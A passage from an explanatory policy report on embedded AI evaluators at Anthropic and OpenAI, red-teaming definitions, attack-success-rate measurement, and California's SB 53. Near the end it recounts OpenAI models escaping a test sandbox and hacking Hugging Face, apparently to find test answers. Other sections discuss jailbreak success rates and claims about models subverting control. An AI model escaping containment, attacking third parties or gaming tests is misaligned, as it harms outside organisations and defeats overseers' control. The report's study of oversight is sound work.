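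The accord's promise is easier for a company to keep than Altman's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI's later programme plausibly satisfies the accord but falls short of what Altman promised. Critics can check a claim of "employee-like access" by asking what employees have that evaluators lack.

### The agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI

Evaluators and academics soon tried to define "embedded" more firmly. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, set out five groups of conditions, covering independence, a range of evaluators and opinions, transparency, protection from retaliation, and access. Its signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, but also staff of METR and Transluce, which do this kind of work. The evaluators therefore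 have a stake in the definition too, for example in its call for funding that continues after an unflattering report.

Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR. Six METR employees work in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company can't veto what they publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The fullest public account of the terms is Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. This is how METR's position at Anthropic and Transluce's at OpenAI compare with the letter:

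| | Open letter's minimum | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models, serious incidents and the company's practices | Risk assessments, including one on how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | A six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | The same as senior staff who do comparable work, with private conversations | "Employee-like", with use of internal tools | A handful of models, selected tests and records; more on request if OpenAI agrees |
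| Pay | None that depends on the findings | Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | No payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Redaction | For a limited time, and only to protect certain interests, such as security and privacy | Any non-public information, in METR's November assessment | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | Full editorial control | No veto for Anthropic | Editorial control, but no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

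Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and it will publish which requests OpenAI approved and which it declined. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details.

The restriction on internal models could hide the most important findings. Suppose Transluce finds that one of OpenAI's internal-only models lies about its work in one test out of five, while the released models almost never do. Transluce's public report would cover only the released models. The complete findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with power would learn of the problem, but customers and legislators wouldn't.

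*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an agreement that gives Apollo Research more time: six people are to spend four months examining whether models try to undermine their developers' control. OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been off for a weekend and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the assessment, but readers might never learn that the system had been off.

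According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI lets Apollo speak with a list of employees. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said employees matter because "They tell you what you're missing." She told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

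OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. The first point is only partly right, because although no official standard seems to exist, the open letter had cited AEF-1 two months earlier, a set of terms that several evaluators had already adopted. Transluce plans to use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

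OpenAI has some reason for caution. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a company with unreleased models would still want visitors to work on company devices at company premises. That concern justifies controls on where evaluators work and what they take off-site, but it explains much less well why they may talk only to people on an approved list.

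Under its other agreement, with OpenAI, METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and it sets its own priorities within that run. METR has employee-like access at Anthropic but a much narrower assignment at OpenAI, so a reader who learns only that a company "has embedded evaluators" knows very little about what they can see.

### Independence by an accountant's standard

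Financial auditing has much older rules on independence. Companies pay their own auditors, so payment alone doesn't disqualify them. But auditors can't own shares in a client, check their own work or have close personal ties to the people whose accounts they examine. Anthropic has adopted part of this test, saying that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

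METR would have most trouble with personal ties. It has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under accountants' rules, which would normally treat an auditor as conflicted if they had lived with or dated someone at the client. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away.

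The objection about authority seems stronger than the one about friendships. METR could keep staff with close friends at Anthropic off that work, although in a field this small that might exclude some of its best people. METR also raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, though its independence depends partly on who made them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. But a bank can't remove its supervisor, while Anthropic could end METR's access at any time and would face only bad publicity.

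Goodfire is the clearest case of an evaluator that would fail a test of independence. OpenAI says Goodfire's main aim is to monitor and debug training runs, primarily for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz writes that this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. An accountant who helped a client prepare its books couldn't audit them afterwards, and a company that helps OpenAI fix a training run is in a similar position, though its work may still make the model safer.

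Apollo has a milder version of the same problem. It has worked with OpenAI to test methods of training models not to scheme, so it may have to judge methods that it helped to develop. Transluce comes closest to meeting the auditors' rules on money, since it accepts no payment for the pilot. It has also kept the right to report what OpenAI withheld, similar to the way a financial auditor who can't get the necessary records has to disclose that and may refuse to give an opinion. Transluce's main limit is scope, because it examines only selected tests, while an auditor's opinion covers the accounts as a whole.

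METR's arrangement with Anthropic probably gives the best access, and Transluce probably has the cleanest finances. Neither arrangement is an audit, because an auditor checks accounts against a standard that the client didn't write, and no such standard exists for the risks of advanced AI. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) objects that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies don't usually make structured claims that outsiders could prove false, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control.

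Apollo's answer is to have developers make such claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or disprove a developer's statements about safety, in line with practice in other industries. Its work at OpenAI is organised around four of them:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert control;
- strong tests do not draw out subversion;
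- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- their reasoning would reveal it if they did.

These are much easier to test than a general claim that a model is safe, and any of them could turn out to be false.

The wording still matters. The models that attacked Hugging Face had broken out of a test, so a developer might say that this was not "internal use" and that the incident counts against only the second claim, not the third. If the second claim were missing from the list, an evaluator could confirm every claim on it without examining the incident. Evaluators would be in a stronger position if they could add their own claims.

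### Working inside on agreed terms

Evaluators accept these terms because working from outside has serious limits. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that outsiders used to receive a model shortly before its release. The Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so testing the finished version could not have caught it. Apollo adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, and evaluators can investigate this more thoroughly with access to its internal workings.

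Outside evaluators can't rely on getting access either. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic didn't give the UK AI Security Institute early access to its model Mythos 5.1, days before it committed to embedded evaluators. If an access agreement has published terms, people can at least see when a company refuses. Apollo greatly values its right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Without that right, evaluators who had seen only one model out of ten might seem to have approved all ten.

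*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends going further, with continuous assessments, detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear way to raise urgent concerns. A six-week pilot is weaker by comparison because the company knows when the evaluators will leave. But both sides can learn from a pilot which records an evaluator needs, and GovAI recommends that developers start now.

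Giving an evaluator more access doesn't always mean the public sees more evidence. For an earlier review of Anthropic's work on automated research, METR saw five passages the company had withheld from the public and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* contained no specific redactions at Anthropic's request. In the autumn METR saw far more, including extensive internal data. It could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers.

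That is a legitimate worry, since a full account of how a company accelerates its research would help its rivals do the same. METR also reduced the damage by publishing a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) fits the result well, because readers mostly had to take METR's word for what it learned through its access.

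METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish that disagreement, which counts in favour of the arrangement.

However, outsiders have little chance of settling the disagreement. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A second organisation could use a repeatable test to check whether it reached METR's conclusion about the same models, but it would first need Anthropic's permission.

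## What counts as red teaming

Developers and researchers use "red teaming" for anything from a six-month project with biosecurity experts to a stranger's half-hour attempt to make a chatbot misbehave. "We red-teamed the model" still sounds like a stronger assurance than "we evaluated it", because a red team acts as the company's enemy and tries to show what an attacker could do, while an in-house evaluator checks what the company claims about its models.

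### From war games to chatbots

The "red" in red teaming comes from a board game. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) recounts that in 1812 the Prussian army adopted *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game in which blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. These were useful because they modelled a particular adversary. A player had to work out what a Soviet commander would do with Soviet forces, which might not be the best move available.

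Military red teams later began to question their own side's thinking as well. Before the 1973 war, Israeli intelligence analysts had agreed that Arab troop movements posed no threat. After the war, Israeli intelligence set up a unit to argue against the prevailing view. The Pentagon did something similar after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Such a team can object to a plan before anyone carries it out. Majumdar and colleagues think AI companies have lost this part of the practice, because they usually start red teaming after they have built the product. They would have the red team start by asking whether the product needs AI at all.

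The US National Security Agency brought red teams into computer security in the 1980s to test classified systems. These teams attacked real systems instead of moving pieces on a map. Over time the target grew from a computer to a whole organisation, including its staff and buildings. Some exercises also test whether the defenders notice an attack and how they respond, which works only if they don't know when it is coming. Afterwards the red team demonstrates the weakness it found to the organisation that hired it and argues for how serious the weakness is. The organisation then works on a fix.

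Much of this disappeared when people began applying the term to language models. CSET describes a contest at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, which the White House co-hosted. Thousands of people signed up to try to make eight models produce outputs they shouldn't, such as a confident wrong answer to a maths problem, or reveal a fake credit card number. The contestants weren't imitating any particular attacker, and they were testing the models' answers rather than the companies behind them. No security team had to detect what they were doing. CSET cites experts who consider this closer to stress testing than to red teaming.

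Some companies kept more of the older practice. Google's red team also tries to steal models or tamper with them, and NVIDIA's covers the whole process of developing a model. The new meaning also extended red teaming to hate speech and bias, which security teams had rarely looked for, and opened it to new people. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes how the DEF CON organisers removed technical barriers so that novices and even children could take part.

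### Four definitions compared

Two influential definitions date from October 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?* (2023) defines red teaming as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" to identify harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. President Biden's executive order on AI defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) call this level of description "strikingly vague".

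NIST has an older, stricter definition in its catalogue of security controls, which Majumdar and colleagues quote. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are working on a fourth definition. Their project, 42119-7, entered the work programme on April 15, 2025, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* sets out its scope.

| | Must testers imitate an attacker? | What they test | What they look for |
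|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | No | AI systems and products, often including data and infrastructure | Harmful capabilities and outputs; threats to infrastructure |
| US executive order, 2023 | No, though they "most often" use adversarial methods | An AI system | Flaws of any kind, including discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse |
| NIST's security catalogue | Yes; they "simulate attempts by adversaries" | An organisation's information systems | Ways to compromise those systems under realistic conditions |
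| ISO/IEC project 42119-7 | Not settled in the scope, which mentions "attack vectors" | All types of AI system | Risks, with procedures for documenting and reporting them |

The three definitions cover different activities. Suppose a pharmacist asks a chatbot ordinary questions about painkillers and finds that some of the doses are wrong. This is red teaming under the Forum's definition and the order's, because wrong doses are harmful outputs and flaws. NIST's definition doesn't cover it, because nobody is attacking anything. A team that broke into the developer's offices to copy the model would clearly meet NIST's definition, but would meet the order's only if an office counts as part of "an AI system".

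The order also described red teaming as "often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers of AI". Collaboration is useful because only the developer can supply a version of the model without safeguards. When Anthropic had biosecurity experts test its models in 2023, it gave them a special interface without the usual monitoring. But the phrase also covers tests in which the developer chooses the testers, the harms, the version of the model and the date, sees the results first and decides what to publish. A company that hires a cyber red team doesn't normally let the staff under test pick the attack. And because the order says "often", it requires neither a controlled environment nor collaboration.

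The definition mattered because the order required developers whose models posed a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health to share the results of all their red-team safety tests, as Gillespie and colleagues explain. A broad definition meant that developers had to share more results. It also left room for a developer with an embarrassing result to argue that the test had been a capability evaluation rather than red teaming. The Frontier Model Forum separates the two by how adversarial the exercise is, which is a matter of degree, and CSET (2025) notes that people often use the terms interchangeably.

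The White House has since rescinded the order, but the Forum's taxonomy of evaluations still uses its definition almost word for word. Here an industry body adopted a government's wording and kept it after the duty to share results had ended.

The ISO/IEC definition may eventually replace it. The planned document is a technical specification, which ranks below a full international standard, and the catalogue lists it as an approved work item, an early stage. ETRI, a South Korean public research institute, is its editor. Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Leads International Standards for AI Safety and Trustworthiness* describes a method that would look for both wrong information and ways around a model's protections, so the pharmacist would probably qualify. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, which lists red teaming among the ways to assess the quality and safety of systems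 that generate text, already builds on the planned document, Part 7.

### Six exercises under one name

Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University made the most thorough early study of the practices people called red teaming. They examined public accounts of six exercises, surveyed 104 research papers on red teaming and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards), and read the comments NIST received when it asked how to carry out the 2023 order. Some of the details below come from the Forum's own case studies and from Gillespie and colleagues.

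| Exercise | Testers | Examples of harmful behaviour published |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Bing Chat | More than 20 company specialists on the bare GPT-4 model, then more than 50 on the product | None |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 41 outside experts | Some |
| DeepMind, Gopher | Another language model | Some |
| Anthropic, Claude 1 | Several hundred crowdworkers | All 38,961 attacks |
| Anthropic, Claude 2 | Biosecurity experts, for more than 150 hours | None |
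| DEF CON, models from several companies | More than 2,000 volunteers | None |

The exercises differed in their purpose, what they tested, who did the testing, what resources the testers had, and what happened afterwards. Anthropic tested Claude 2 for risks to national security, while most of the others had a goal as loose as finding "harmful" behaviour. Microsoft tested both a bare model and a finished product, which can give very different results.

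How much time testers had affected what they found. Two of the exercises with experts lasted six or seven months, while crowdworkers and volunteers had about 30 to 50 minutes for a task. Testers with so little time would have missed a danger that took a day to uncover, and some kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce.

None of the six exercises led to a decision not to release the model. Feffer and colleagues suggest that conflicts of interest may keep a company's own staff from ever recommending that a release be blocked, and that outsiders who might recommend it have no power to enforce it. That would be very different from reporting to somebody with the authority to act. The lack of a decision against release doesn't prove that the exercises failed, since the developers may have fixed enough of the problems. In every case the red team found harmful behaviour that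 more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

Only half of the exercises led to published examples of that behaviour. Developers have a fair reason to withhold instructions that would help an attacker, but that reason doesn't apply to the cost of the exercise or to a list of the risks they knowingly left untested. None of them disclosed the full cost, and Feffer and colleagues would like every report to include such a list. Developers often gave just as little detail about what they fixed.

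The research papers varied as much as the exercises. Of the 104, 69 dealt only with what Feffer and colleagues call dissentive risks, such as hate speech, where people disagree about what is harmful. Another 19 dealt only with consentive risks, such as leaking private data, which they consider unacceptable in any context. They conclude that the field spends too much effort on dissentive risks. This conclusion depends on how they classified the risks. They count bomb-making instructions as dissentive, partly because similar information is on Wikipedia, and many developers would object to that classification.

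In its comments to NIST, Google complained that people used "red-teaming" as a "catch-all", which it called "confusing and potentially counter-productive". Other companies also asked for a clear definition. They were less keen on firm duties. Google wanted guidelines to require outside red teams only "where necessary and technologically feasible", and argued that many findings need not become public unless users had to act or someone had already exploited the flaw. Civil society groups wanted outsiders involved from the start.

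Feffer and colleagues conclude that presenting red teaming as the answer to every safety concern "verges on security theater", meaning measures that look protective but protect little. They concede that it may be a valuable "big-tent idea" for many kinds of testing, and that companies may be doing effective work privately. Six exercises, known mostly from the companies' own accounts, are not enough to judge how well developers test their models, but they do show that outsiders learn very little from the statement "we red-teamed it".

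### Duties on both sides

Three of the same researchers later helped to write *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), which argues that AI red teaming should be made stricter by becoming a branch of cyber red teaming. The paper draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. None of the AI papers reported that the two sides agreed on terms before the test. None of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component, even though an attacker would use whichever way in was easier.

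The proposal's main import from cybersecurity is a set of duties that bind both sides. Before the test, the host organisation and the red team write rules of engagement, which fix the scope, the kind of attacker to imitate and the limits. The host then has to:

- protect testers who act in good faith from legal action;
- let them publish what they found after a grace period;
- keep them informed about what happens to their report.

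The red team has to stay within the agreed limits, act as the agreed type of attacker, report weaknesses responsibly and, if it isn't in charge of disclosure, consider checking what the host did about them. Under these rules, a developer could delay the publication of unfavorable findings but not suppress them. By contrast, one contract that OpenAI has released required testers to get the company's written approval before publishing anything.

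A case from 2023 shows why the duties matter. Researchers found they could make ChatGPT reveal pieces of its training data, and told OpenAI. Feffer and colleagues report that OpenAI made changes only after the researchers published their paper, 90 days later. Sinha and colleagues report that Google then released models with the same weakness, and think better coordination might have prevented the release.

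Critics of this approach argue that AI differs too much from ordinary software, and that cybersecurity's rules would impose the wrong structure on a field still changing fast. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers don't care whether a weakness lies in the model or in the software around it. That reply is convincing for break-ins and theft, but less so for wrong painkiller doses, where there is no attacker. Cyber red teams have also traditionally focused on harm to the organisation rather than to its customers. Under the proposal, red teams would address this by consulting psychologists, chemists and other specialists when an exercise covers harm to people.

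The host's duty to fix flaws also needs adjusting. Programmers can remove many software flaws with a small change to the code, but some weaknesses in AI models have had no known remedy for a decade. Sinha and colleagues propose that the host instead assume the model is insecure and limit the damage with several layers of protection around it.

### The people who do the testing

In practice, the people who do the testing decide what counts as a harm. Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research, compare red teamers with the people who remove disturbing posts from social media. The platforms first relied on their own engineers, who underestimated the abuse that women and minorities faced. AI companies' employees could make the same mistake, as they often have little training in law, ethics or other cultures. They may also be unable to refuse the work, and non-disclosure agreements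 may stop them from talking about it. Some outside experts receive free use of the product or a line on their CV instead of money. Gillespie and colleagues wrote an essay rather than a field study, and they complain that outsiders get few chances to study commercial red teams.

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who had made or reused public collections of red-teaming prompts. Fifteen were doctoral students, one was still at high school, and all had a background in computer science. Twenty saw red teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts, to find as many successful attacks and cover as much of the space as possible. The other two saw it as detecting bad content, with labels that define in advance what is bad.

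Nineteen of the 22 worked only with single messages, so their tests would miss harm that develops slowly, like the widower's. Only three of the people interviewed worked in industry, so the study provides little evidence about red teams inside companies. But the prompt collections are public, and developers can use them. A search for successful attacks also needs a score, usually the attack success rate.

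### How 1% and 63% can describe the same model

An attack success rate is the share of attempts to draw out forbidden behaviour that succeed. The figure depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. Suppose an attack works in 1% of independent tries. If 100 tries count as one attempt, which succeeds when any of them does, the success rate is about 63%, because the chance that all 100 fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. In general, an attack that works with probability *p* succeeds at least once in *K* independent tries with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

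If an attack works on 1% of tries, a developer that counts single tries can report a success rate of 1%, while a critic who counts any success in 100 tries reports 63%. Both figures are correct, but the lower one describes someone who tries once and the higher one someone who keeps trying. If the developer closed every account after five attempts and attackers couldn't open new ones, the right figure would be about 5%. Which figure to use depends on the attacker the red team is modelling, and many exercises never specify one.

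Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this kind of mismatch in published research. One study reported that its new attack succeeded against a model 89% of the time, and an established attack only 31%. But the new attack had 392 tries at each request, from which a scoring program chose the most promising answer, while the established attack had one. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial that counts how many patients survive two years on a new drug and three years on the old one.

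The researchers also tested whether elaborate attacks work better than repeating the same request. They took 160 requests from another study and sent each one, unaltered, to an older Llama 2 model 50 times. Under one setting, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best specialised attack in the original study scored 88% on the same model, also with about 50 tries. The two studies used different graders, so the gap isn't exact, but most of the specialised attacks scored below 60%.

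The formula can't convert one published figure into the other, because an average doesn't show how the risk is spread across requests. Suppose testers put 100 dangerous requests to two models. Model A has a 1% chance of complying with each request, while model B always complies with one of them and never with the other 99. Both score 1% on single tries. If the testers try every request 100 times, model A will comply at least once with about 63 of the requests, and model B with only one. A reader needs the results for each request to tell the models apart.

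Two success rates can also differ because of the requests or the grader. The 160 requests were labeled "harmful" because their authors had based them on the usage policies of large AI companies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests about political activities and judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, might break it in seven and clearly wouldn't in two. The original study had reported success rates above 80% for this category on two OpenAI models, which suggested that the safeguards had failed. The test had little construct validity, because many of the successful attacks it counted were answers to reasonable questions.

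Even a grader that is equally accurate for two models can make one look worse. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each give harmful answers half the time, and the grader is right about 80% of each model's answers. This is what would happen with 100 answers from each:

| | Harmful answers the grader catches (of 50) | Harmless answers it wrongly flags (of 50) | Reported attack success rate |
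|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 38 | 8 | 46% |
| Second model | 45 | 15 | 60% |

The second model appears much less safe, although the only difference is in the grader's mistakes. Something similar happened with Claude 2.1, which had a distinctive way of responding safely that automatic graders often marked as harmful. They rarely made this mistake with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the grader's error rates separately for each model.

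Comparisons in system cards need the same care. Astra had a higher refusal rate than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's test of attempts to get around its cybersecurity rules. This difference is a fair measure of progress if both models faced the same requests the same number of times and the grader marked both equally accurately.

A red team doesn't have to measure a failure rate. If it gets a model to give real help with a weapon once, it has proved that the weakness exists, and the developer can start work on it without knowing whether the failure rate is 1% or 63%. CSET warns that people often treat red teaming as a guarantee of safety, but failing to find a weakness can't prove that none exists.

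### A broad definition or a strict one

The argument for a broad definition is mainly about who gets to take part. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), a report based on 26 interviews and three public events, asks who gets to define bad behaviour by a model, and whether the public is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". It calls for a process that goes beyond testing systems after they are built. If only trained people imitating attackers count as red teamers, a developer can treat the wrong doses the pharmacist found as feedback and leave them out of its red-teaming report. That definition would also exclude the volunteers at DEF CON and most tests for bias.

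A strict definition of red teaming would let outsiders catch a company that falsely claimed to have done it. Suppose the term meant that a team had imitated a stated kind of attacker, tested the whole product under written rules, and reported to somebody who could stop the release. A journalist or regulator could then find out whether a developer had done this. Under the 2023 order, almost any organised attempt to find faults would count. CSET warned regulators in 2023 that a testing requirement without an agreed definition would be "wide open for interpretation".

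But a strict legal definition of red teaming could leave some harms untested. A developer could meet its legal duty in full by running one rigorous exercise against simulated hackers, and never look for harms that involve no attacker, such as wrong medical advice or dependence on a chatbot.

The term "red teaming" can be broad when it is used to invite people to look for problems. When a developer cites red teaming as evidence, whether to satisfy a law or to reassure customers, the details of the testing matter more than the name. Feffer and colleagues drew up a list of questions that would supply most of those details, such as which version of the model the team tested, what threat it had in mind, how much time it had, who received the report and who was responsible for the fixes. Chouldechova and colleagues' work adds the number of tries and the grader's error rates. If a law required developers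 to publish the answers, the report could still include findings such as wrong doses that a pharmacist noticed in the model's answers, but the company would have to disclose how long each tester had, even if it was only half an hour.

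## What counts as a deployment, a frontier model and an incident

SB 53 ties its main duties to particular events. A developer must publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model, and must tell the state when it discovers a critical safety incident. The developer can often keep an event private if it doesn't fit those terms.

The terms had their first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal evaluation. State officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in.

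### Deployment

Under the enacted text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party to use, copy, modify or combine with other software. A company's own staff are presumably not a third party, so thousands of its engineers could use a model daily for a year without the company deploying it in the legal sense. OpenAI's framework uses the word more broadly, since it requires some protections for "large-scale internal deployment".

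The public learns much less about a model that stays inside the company. When a large developer deploys a new frontier model, it has to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. For internal use, it only has to send a summary to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said at a hearing transcribed by CalMatters that an earlier version would have required companies to publish such assessments.

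The definition also excludes access that a developer gives mainly for "developing or evaluating" the model. Without this exception, a company might have to publish its report before letting METR test the model. But suppose a developer opens a new model to everyone as a free "experimental preview", and two million people use it for homework and programming. The developer could argue that it is still evaluating the model and can delay its report until the official launch. A regulator could reply that the users aren't evaluating the model. The law sets no limit on the size of an evaluation, so the answer would depend on the company's main purpose, which outsiders would struggle to establish.

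The EU AI Act uses "deployer" to mean the business or public body that uses an AI system in its work, rather than the developer. A developer's main duties begin when it places a model on the market, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays. The free preview would probably count, whatever the developer called it.

### Frontier models

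"Frontier" suggests the few most capable models at a given moment. The Frontier Model Forum used the word that way in 2023, for large general-purpose models that exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing ones. This definition would be awkward in a law, because a model could stop meeting it when a rival released a better one, even though the model would be as dangerous as before.

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the individual calculations a computer performs. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

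California's count includes later training as well as the first run. If a developer used 7 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and the model would qualify as a "frontier model". It would not qualify before the reinforcement learning, so an accident at that point might not involve a frontier model. The text doesn't mention computing that went into a different model. A developer could use a frontier model's answers to train a much smaller one with 10^24 operations, and the smaller model would fall outside the law regardless of how much it learned from the larger one.

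Models below the threshold can already cause trouble. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which Claude models had got into real organisations' systems. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told California legislators in August that "one non frontier model" was involved. She also raised the question of whether the threshold should be lower (both statements are in the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). SB 53 encourages developers to report critical safety incidents with such models but doesn't require them to.

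Even legislators seem unsure which companies the law covers. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. But San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, published when the governor signed the law, listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI as companies the law covered.

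The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027 and every year after, whether to change the definition of a frontier model and the two definitions of a frontier developer. The department must consider whether outsiders could check who is covered. It does not have to review the definition of "critical safety incident."

### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

OpenAI had been testing how well several models could hack. It had reduced their tendency to refuse and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, to measure their full ability. The models got out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for the August hearing, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between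 July 9 and July 13.

Hugging Face detected the attack and stopped it on its own systems before it knew where it came from. It announced the break-in on July 16, and five days later OpenAI said its models were responsible. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI (2026) later said it had never intended to release. Because SB 53 requires a public report only when a developer deploys a model, OpenAI might never have had to publish anything about the prototype.

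OpenAI described the event as a "security incident during model evaluation" and as "an unprecedented cyber incident". *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used nearly the same words as the first description. Anthropic's post described its own cases as "three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations". These descriptions are fair, and "unprecedented" does not downplay the event. But neither company used the phrase "loss of control" in these descriptions, and that phrase has legal consequences in California.

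In August, legislators asked about the phrase "loss of control". John Lindsay of OpenAI replied that it has both technical and legal meanings, and that the company considers factors such as whether a model is working towards its assigned goal and whether people could contain it. He wouldn't classify the event until OpenAI had finished its investigation. The first factor helps OpenAI, because the models were trying to do well on the test. But they had left the environment OpenAI built to contain them, and Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, was the one that stopped it, so the second factor doesn't help the company.

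Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, said people would probably have called the same break-in "a dangerous act of cyber-espionage" if a foreign state had carried it out. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED quoted him in *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

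A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services after discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told the August hearing that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the local news site Mission Local. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

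| Kind of incident | What must have happened | The Hugging Face case |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or tampering | Somebody gets at a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and a person dies or suffers an injury | No report of either |
| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, comes true and does harm | No deaths or injuries, and no sign of damage near $1 billion |
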